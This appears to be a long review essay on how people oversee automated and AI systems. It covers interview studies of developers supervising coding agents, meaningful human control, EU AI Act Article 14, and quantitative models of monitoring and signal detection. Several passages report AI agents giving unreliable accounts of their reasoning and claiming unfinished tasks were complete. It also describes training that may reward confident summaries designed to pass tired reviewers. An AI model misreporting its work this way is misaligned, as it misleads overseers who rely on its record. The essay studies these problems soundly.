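In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied a new group of supervisors, software developers who give programming tasks to AI agents. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers let the developers define oversight for themselves and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They then sorted the answers into themes and found four forms of oversight.

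| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They felt they had little control over the agent and knew little about how it worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split up the task and sometimes wrote the key lines of code themselves | They could not always tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
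| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at logs and took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble | The agent's account of its reasons was unreliable, and correcting it partway often failed |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests or had another AI model assess the work | They understood code they had not written less well, and had to review it again after every correction |

Monitoring is central to most models of supervisory control, but these developers rarely did it, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers planned carefully, splitting the work into pieces small enough for the agent to finish quickly. A modeller who assumed that supervisors watch a running process would have measured an activity these developers mostly skipped. The result may not hold for longer tasks, where a mistake has more time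 to grow.

The developers spent more of their effort on review, though how strictly they reviewed depended on the job. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. To cope with the volume, they used four rules of thumb. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. The last rule is the most worrying, because developers are least able to check the agent's work on those subjects. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

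The study relies on developers' accounts of their work, which the researchers did not observe. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft, and the division into stages came partly from the interview questions. Interviews with 17 people can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the rules of thumb as necessary adaptations to a job that nobody could do exhaustively. Whether the rules are good adaptations depends on how many faults they miss, which the interviews could not measure.

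### Do AI agents push humans out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent must pursue their own goals while supervising it. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than they can review them and repeatedly asks for permission to continue, so they get tired and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice at the work itself, and beginners may never learn it well enough to judge the agent's results.

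Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop that did not arise in Bainbridge's plants. Companies commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may unintentionally favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then scrutinise the next version even less.

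The paper argues a position, reports no experiment of its own, and presents the loop only as a possibility. Its evidence for declining skills comes largely from other uses of AI, including an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It also cites developers' complaints about tedious supervision and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. A single interview with each developer also cannot show that anyone's abilities have declined.

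Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, which is more mentally demanding. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people cannot learn to cope. They have a better answer to the idea that clearer explanations will solve the problem, which is that a tired person may not read an explanation carefully and the explanation may be wrong. Others expect AI systems to become so well aligned with human wishes that oversight is unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that regulations require oversight now.

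Some of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies resemble Bainbridge's, such as regular practice without the AI. They also suggest that users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Although they argue for attending to human needs, they also propose measuring the operator. An employer could check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. If an overseer disagrees with the agent less often over time, the agent may have improved or the overseer may have stopped thinking, and planted errors can help to show which. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that the measures may lose their value once they become targets.

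### What can a designer decide from such findings?

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops held to guide the design of a screen for overseers. Four groups of three, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, checked an AI system's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline cases were fair. They wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers, and they made paper mock-ups of screens that would provide these things. Faas and colleagues derived 12 design considerations from the results and a theory of what makes work satisfying.

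A designer could reasonably decide from this to put borderline answers at the top of the screen. The workshops do not show how many answers to put there, or how many wrong grades would go unnoticed further down. Similarly, Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift does not specify how short the period can be. Sometimes a qualitative finding is enough. A designer who has seen anaesthetic teams rebuild the same screen before every operation does not need statistics to justify letting them save it. But qualitative findings, like the written principles that the Sarasota workshop recommended, do not help with trade-offs.

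Modellers can also object that a description cannot be tested if it rules nothing out. If human variability explains both accidents and recoveries, any outcome fits the explanation. Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" but give no method for finding those limits.

Critics of the modellers had made much the same charge against them. *Human factors and folk models* gives the example of complacency, a tendency to rely too much on automation. If an investigator blames complacency for an operator's failure to notice a fault, and that failure is the only evidence of complacency, the investigator has only renamed it. The paper contrasts such labels with more specific concepts that researchers can measure. In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rejected a similar criticism of workload, trust and situation awareness (an operator's grasp of what is going on).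 They argued that experiments could refute claims about all three and that the concepts helped to predict performance.

Both sides thus accept that evidence should be able to count against a claim about operators, and some qualitative claims meet this standard. Bainbridge's argument implies that operators who regularly run a plant by hand will take over better than colleagues who only watch, and an experiment could show that they do not. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer would be weakened if people caught as many planted errors after a year of oversight as in their first month. The claim that variability is indispensable is much harder to test, because someone would first have to name a task and a procedure and predict what will go wrong if operators follow the procedure exactly.

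## The case for letting law and ethics define the operator's role

Modellers and researchers who study operators at work disagree about methods, but both groups want operators to perform well. Many lawyers and philosophers think someone must first decide what the operator should do and be responsible for. They regard this as a decision about values, which cannot be settled by measuring performance.

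The debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action after launch, illustrates the case for letting law and ethics define the operator's role. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three objections to them. The first is that machines of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between a fighter and a civilian. The second is that a machine, however advanced, should never control whether a person lives or dies. The third is that if such a weapon kills unlawfully, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

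If engineers showed that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, they could in principle answer the objection that it endangers civilians. That evidence would not answer the objection that a machine should not make life-and-death decisions, which applies even to a perfect machine. A critic might reply that saving civilians matters more than who makes the decision, but that is also a moral judgement, which testing the weapon cannot settle.

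The argument also applies to civilian work. Suppose a computer deciding welfare claims makes slightly fewer errors on its own than with an official who can overrule it. Removing the official would score better in a model that counts errors. A legislature might keep the official anyway, because it thinks a rejected claimant is owed a hearing from a person who can change the decision and answer for it. Quantitative models already depend on choices of this kind, such as the weights in the optimal control model. Sheridan saw the difficulty of making these choices as an obstacle to analysis, but those who start from law and ethics see it as a reason to leave the choices to legislators, courts and the people affected.

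### Meaningful human control

The campaign against autonomous weapons popularised the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans, not computers, should retain control of decisions to use lethal force and moral responsibility for them. Many states and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

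They argue that having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. Causal influence is not enough either, because a person can affect the outcome without understanding what the system can do. Some forms of legal liability require only simple causal control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government simply declares the operator responsible, the declaration may be unfair and hard to enforce.

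Their definition adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and help someone, but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions that a system must meet.

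The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave in different circumstances. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and change its behaviour accordingly. Their example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

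A high score on ordinary photographs therefore does not show that a system tracks the relevant reasons, although a test with huskies in snow would expose the fault. No test can determine whose reasons the system should track, or how reliably it should track them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave both questions to be settled case by case. They also accept that a system can track bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is to blame.

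The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The familiar example is a drunk driver who is too impaired to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they earlier chose to drink. The same reasoning applies to pilots with an automatic collision-avoidance system, who normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. A pilot who failed to check beforehand whether the system would allow them to do their duty may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them did their work badly, the responsibility may lie with that person instead.

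Both kinds of understanding must be present in the same person. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want training and institutions designed along with the machine. Unlike some critics of autonomous weapons, they do not require a human to approve each attack, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough for careful planning to be enough.

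Their account is influential in philosophy, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as the administration of justice and access to education. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the requirement in five paragraphs (text as of 27 July 2026).

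Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The system's developer (the provider) can build these in or identify measures for the organisation using the system (the deployer) to put in place. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

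| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | What share of malfunctions they should detect |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | How much reliance is too much |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | How often they may be wrong |
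| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time they need to decide |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | How quickly they must act |

Paragraph 5 concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

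The only number in Article 14 is two, the number of checkers, and the article sets no numerical standard for an overseer's performance. This is defensible in a law that covers both courts and machinery, because a detection rate that is adequate for one might be dangerously low for the other. However, an inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists but has no figure for judging whether the person beside it would press it in time.

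The article also defines the operator's role indirectly. It obliges the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains. Neither provision specifies what an individual overseer is accountable for after missing a fault.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

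### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Like Article 14, this wording includes no number. It also does not specify when the human must exercise that judgment.

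A commentary in War on the Rocks defends the word "judgment" over the more common "human in the loop". It argues that "loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the important judgment comes when someone authorises force before launching the weapon. On this reading, an operator could fulfil the role mainly through what Sheridan called planning and teaching. Article 14, by contrast, requires people to be able to monitor the system and intervene while it runs. The two policies describe different jobs because each authority wants to protect something different, not because they rely on rival findings about human attention.

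The Department of Defense directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

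### The moral crumple zone

Holding a human ultimately responsible can be unjust if they have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

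One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

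The operators had some causal responsibility, because their decision made the accident worse, but they lacked the information they needed to use their control well. Judging the decision fairly means asking what a competent operator would have done with the same instruments and training. Bainbridge and Hollnagel analysed operators' errors in much the same way, but Elish is concerned with who bears the blame.

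Drawing on Elish's work, Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers of AI can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. They consider it especially dangerous to give overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm, because this also creates an illusion of human control.

### The Dagstuhl framework

At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, Gaube and colleagues developed a framework for avoiding this outcome. The participants included psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars as well as computer scientists. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. An organisation must assign the work explicitly, train people for it and give them the authority to act.

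The framework separates the task from its oversight, which it divides into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist might correct the report on one patient, which is real-time oversight. A system designer might notice that accuracy is falling across many scans and retrain the system, which is systemic oversight. A compliance officer might use patient reports to require that retraining. The radiologist then shares responsibility for the system, and can pass on a problem that correcting a single report would not solve.

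Each layer of the framework comes with practical questions. Do the overseers have the right information, can they notice the important signs in it, and do they interpret those signs correctly? Are they able to act, and is a suitable action available without unacceptable drawbacks? Gaube and colleagues turned these questions into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The template can therefore uncover a badly defined role on paper, but the case studies did not test whether organisations that use it suffer fewer harmful errors.

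### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

Real-time oversight is hardest to arrange for AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that the AI Act does not necessarily classify agents as high-risk. They also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without humans. Baum and colleagues propose supplementing those rules with "anticipatory oversight", in which a person sets, before the agent starts, the conditions under which it may act.

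One example is the head of a research group who uses an agent to handle dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent. But if she only reviews general patterns afterwards, she may discover a problem too late. Over a week, the agent might decline many requests from students because they come at short notice and conflict with earlier appointments. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they violate her commitment to supervising students.

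The operator should therefore write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not decide a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with the agenda and revises the agenda. This replaces much of her monitoring with planning, teaching and learning, three of the other activities in the five-activity scheme. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already moved in this direction by using standing instructions and reviewing runs afterwards.

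Baum and colleagues combine this role with "strict moral answerability". If the agent harms someone whom the research head had a duty to protect, she owes that person an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. If she can justify the agenda, or show that she could not have known about the gap in it, she deserves no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the research head had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harm of that type.

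The reply gives the injured person someone to turn to, but it also brings the research head close to Elish's crumple zone, since she must answer for actions she did not control. Baum and colleagues guard against this by distinguishing owing an answer from deserving blame, and by making the provider answerable too if the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda. Both protections depend on institutions that respect them, and an employer looking for someone to discipline may treat an explanation as an admission of fault.

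### What if nobody can perform the duty?

Modellers can reply to all these proposals, with good reason, that a duty nobody can perform is empty. A law that requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias cannot make them notice the next error. The participants in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops had only seconds for each answer, and a rule requiring them to verify every grade would only have determined whom to blame for the wrong grades, without giving them more time. To find out whether people can perform such a duty, someone has to measure how they do under realistic conditions.

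Some of the strongest advocates of a legal or ethical definition concede that it needs empirical testing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want data on whether drivers are able and motivated to do what an automated car expects of them. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and acknowledge that legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. Baum and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether people and systems can meet the demands their paper sets out. They cite tests in which AI agents reported unfinished tasks as complete, which would mislead anyone who relied on the agent's own record.

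A finding that people cannot perform a duty rules out continuing as before, but it does not determine what to do instead. An engineer might conclude that the duty should be removed. Baum and colleagues conclude that the organisation should not deploy the system until someone can oversee it properly. An employer could also slow the system down or hire more overseers. The choice depends on who would bear the burden of each option.

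The two-person rule in Article 14 illustrates what each side can contribute. Suppose each checker misses one false identification in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second checker simply follows the first, both will miss one in ten, and the second check adds nothing. The law requires separate checks, but only an experiment can show whether they are independent in practice. Even if they are, someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable to impose one missed error in a hundred on the people the system wrongly identifies.

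## Can a model predict when a supervisor notices and answers a failure?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect malfunctions, but does not specify what share they should catch. Supplying a figure would require predicting whether a person will look in the right place, recognise a failure and respond in time. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) considered monitoring and failure detection perhaps the central tasks of a supervisor, because the automatic system handles control while everything is normal. Very little research had studied supervisors directly at the time, so Moray extrapolated mostly from laboratory experiments on attention.

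### How often an instrument needs a look

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, started from the fact that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time. An operator with several instruments has to look at them one after another, and each reading keeps changing while the operator looks elsewhere. Senders used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to calculate how often the operator needs to look.

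A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency in its movement. According to the theorem, someone who reads a pointer at regular intervals can reconstruct its whole movement if they take at least 2W readings per second. For a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz (Hz), or one cycle every two seconds, they must therefore read it at least once per second. If they read it less often, the pointer can swing out and back unseen between readings.

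Suppose an operator watches three dials with bandwidths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 Hz, and each look takes 0.4 seconds. The operator must look at them 1, 0.4 and 0.2 times per second, or 1.6 times in all, which takes 64% of the operator's time. Adding a second 0.5 Hz dial raises the total to 2.6 looks per second, which would take 104%. The model therefore predicts, before anyone builds the panel, that one person cannot follow all four dials.

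Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, also worked out how long a look should last. They assumed that people take in information at a fixed rate, so a more precise reading takes longer. The share of time that one instrument requires is

T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

where A is the typical size of the pointer's movement, E the error the operator can tolerate, K the time needed per bit of information and C the time for moving the eyes and for the shortest possible look. If K is 0.05 seconds, C is 0.2 seconds and A is 16 times E, a look takes 0.4 seconds, as in the example. Halving the permitted error adds one bit and 0.05 seconds to each look, and the three original dials then take 72% of the operator's time instead of 64%.

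Even when the total is below 100%, the operator can miss something. Two dials may have to be checked at the same moment, and while the operator reads one, the pointer on the other may cross a limit and return. Senders and colleagues proposed treating the instruments as a queue for the operator's attention.

### How people departed from the model

In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that best fits the results:

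looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The model predicts 2W, so the fit was good. Senders later repeated the experiment with six dials and five high-school students. The results again fell almost exactly on a straight line, but a much flatter one:

looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

According to this line, people looked at the fastest dial (0.48 Hz) about 0.47 times per second, half as often as the model required. They looked at the slowest (0.03 Hz) about 0.20 times per second, more than three times as often as required. The total number of looks required does not explain the change, because the bandwidths added up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so the model required 2.4 looks per second in each. The fitted lines imply that people made about 3.1 looks per second with four dials and 1.8 with six.

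Senders suggested that people forgot where the slow pointers were and had to check them again. They may also have judged both a pointer's position and its speed, which in theory halves the number of looks needed. That could explain a flatter line, but not the difference between four dials and six.

More fundamentally, Senders and colleagues noted that the task never required anyone to reconstruct a signal. Most operators do "check-reading", where they only need to know whether a value is within its limits. A pointer that stays far from its limit needs few looks, however fast it moves. In the four-dial experiment, all the pointers had the same typical swing and equally distant limits, so the faster ones still needed proportionally more looks. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that this proportion would not have held if the limits had differed, as they usually do in a real plant.

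Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students, who each watched seven 90-second videos. The line was almost the same as Senders's. Unlike Senders, they could also record where each pointer was when people looked at it. People were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers. These results contradict a model in which people look at fixed intervals and support another of Senders's models, conditional sampling, in which the last reading influences when the observer looks again.

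The position of the dials also mattered, although the model has no term for it. The number of looks rose more than twice as steeply with bandwidth when the fastest dials were in the middle of the panel as when they were in the corners.

Looking often at a dial did not ensure that people noticed what happened on it. The students caught about half the crossings, and only 31% on the slowest dial, although they looked at that dial far more often than the model required. Part of the reason is that a key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. The sampling theorem guarantees that an observer can reconstruct a movement from all the readings, including later ones, but the observer may still miss a crossing when it happens.

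Moray reported that beginners look around a panel in very different patterns, some going round it clockwise, but that after several hours of practice they look at the instruments at close to the predicted rates. Moray concluded that they unconsciously learn how each instrument behaves. But the students in the 2018 replication favoured the fast dials within the first 15 seconds of a video.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (*Expectancy or Salience?*, 2023) tested another explanation, that people see the movement out of the corner of the eye. They showed 33 students the same videos, shortened to a minute, with and without a mask that hid everything except a small circle around where the student was looking. Looks per second rose by 0.47 for each extra hertz of bandwidth without the mask, but by only 0.095 with it. Learning played some part, since even with the mask the students favoured the fast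 dials more by the end of each minute, and longer practice might have strengthened this effect. But much of the pattern that Senders had attributed to expectation depended on peripheral vision. The model may therefore fail for a supervisor who must call up each reading on a separate screen, where no movement attracts the eye.

Looks also vary in length more than a fixed 0.4 seconds suggests. Moray and a colleague recorded the eye movements of radar operators, who seldom looked at a board full of written information. When they did, there was a 69% chance they would still be looking at it a second later. If that chance stays constant, a look at the board lasts about three seconds on average, during which the operator cannot watch anything else.

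### Signal detection and base rates

An operator who looks at the right instrument still has to decide whether it shows a failure. Signal detection theory describes this decision in terms of sensitivity, which is how well the operator can tell a failure from normal operation, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the operator requires before raising an alarm. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces the practice of treating a human monitor as a signal detector back at least to Sorkin and Woods in 1985.

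In the simplest version, each check gives the operator an impression of how abnormal the system seems. The impressions vary around 0 when the system is normal and around a higher value, d′, when it has failed, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The operator raises an alarm whenever the impression exceeds the criterion, c. Then

share of failures detected = Φ(d′ − c)

share of normal checks that cause a false alarm = Φ(−c)

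where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An operator who detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal checks has a d′ of about 2.93 and a criterion of about 1.64.

The practical value of these figures depends on the base rate, which is how often failures occur. Suppose that one check in 1,000 finds the system in a failed state. In 100,000 checks there are 100 failures, of which the operator detects 90. The other 99,900 checks produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real. If one check in ten involved a failure, 67% of the same operator's alarms would be real.

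A stricter criterion makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the operator misses more failures. The table shows this trade-off when the operator's sensitivity stays the same and one failure occurs per 1,000 checks.

| Criterion | Failures detected | False alarms on normal checks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 2.58 | 64% | 0.5% | 11% |
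| 3.09 | 43% | 0.1% | 30% |

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed failure is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the criterion in the second row of the table gives the lowest expected harm. An ideal operator with this sensitivity would then miss a quarter of all failures, so a missed failure does not by itself show that an operator was careless. To reduce misses without adding false alarms, a designer has to make failures easier to recognise.

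The same arithmetic applies to automatic alarms, which people come to ignore when many of them are false. *Humans and Automation* attributes many false alarms to designers who do not consider the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events.

Signal detection theory also helps to interpret the experiment with the mask. Hiding the other dials reduced the share of crossings that people caught from 47% to 31%, and their false key presses from about 0.12 to 0.06 per second. People might have caught fewer crossings because they could see less, but a loss of sensitivity would not reduce false alarms if the criterion stayed the same. Eisma and colleagues inferred that people with a full view had a looser criterion and pressed the key more readily.

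The theory is harder to apply outside the laboratory because the analyst must count the occasions on which the operator could have raised a false alarm. A reviewer who accepts or rejects 50 documents has 50 such occasions. A supervisor who watches a plant through a quiet night has no obvious number of them, so the false-alarm rate depends on whether the analyst counts each glance, minute or hour as one.

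### Complacency and over-trust

People may also look less often because they rely too much on the automation, through complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. The effect appeared when people had other tasks besides monitoring the automated system. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

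This result partly counters the objection that "complacency" is just another name for failing to notice. The researchers compared performance under different conditions, so they did not have to infer complacency from a single missed failure. Senders's model can explain why extra tasks make detection worse, since those tasks leave less time for looking, but it has no term for what the operator believes about the machine, so it cannot explain an effect of the automation's reliability.

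Lijo's model does include such a belief. It concerns a worker who checks a draft produced by AI. The draft contains an error with probability q, and the chance of finding the error within V minutes of checking is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on. Under these assumptions, the checking time that minimises the total expected cost is

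V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q₀, checking is not worth the time. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Then q₀ is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten contains an error, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each, and about 0.85% of drafts will go out with an error. A worker who wrongly believes that only one draft in 100 contains an error will check each for less than a minute, and about 8.5% will go out with an error. The second worker looks more productive because the time lost to missed errors comes later.

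In the model, a well-informed worker spends less time checking as the AI improves, and the share of errors that escape stays at 0.85% until the AI's own error rate falls below that level. Better AI therefore saves time at first without making the finished work more accurate. Making errors easier to find improves accuracy and lowers the total cost.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer checked drafts containing nine figures each against company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let an error through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. The model had predicted the direction of these changes, but it had also predicted that checking would increase gradually with the error rate. The reviewer instead switched between checking almost nothing and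 almost everything. The experiment does not show whether people behave in either way.

### From noticing to answering

A failure can do harm even if the operator notices it, because the response takes time. The total time is the sum of several parts:

response time = wait until the next look + time to recognise the failure + time to choose and carry out an action

Senders's model gives a rough estimate of how soon an operator will look at a dial after a failure. A 0.1 Hz dial needs a look every 5 seconds, so the average delay is 2.5 seconds for an operator who follows the model. Choosing an action takes longer when there are more possibilities. Senders and colleagues cite old measurements by Merkel, in which people took 187 milliseconds to respond to a single known signal and 622 to respond to any one of ten. Looking and choosing both take little time compared with diagnosing an unfamiliar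 fault, and none of these models estimates how long diagnosis takes.

To judge whether a system is safe, a designer needs to know how much response times vary as well as their average. Consider an automated car that asks the driver to take over 6 seconds before it reaches an obstacle. In this invented example, two groups of drivers both have a median takeover time of 3 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the time is 0.2 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. About 3 drivers in 10,000 respond too late in the first group, compared with about 1,200 in 10,000 in the second.

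The evidence was also weakest on how supervisors change from watching to acting. Moray argued that a practised supervisor follows a largely unconscious routine when looking over the system, and returns to conscious control when something abnormal happens. The supervisor can then invent a new action, but has limited memory to work with and decides more slowly. Moray found almost no research on how an abnormal event interrupts the routine. Models based on steady watching are therefore of little help in understanding the first moments after a failure, when a supervisor is most needed.

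### People checking AI agents

An AI agent's log has no moving pointer, so Senders's formula does not determine how often someone should read it. Signal detection theory still applies when a person must accept or reject the agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such decisions, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent did tasks in a web browser and recorded its steps in text and screenshots.

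In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

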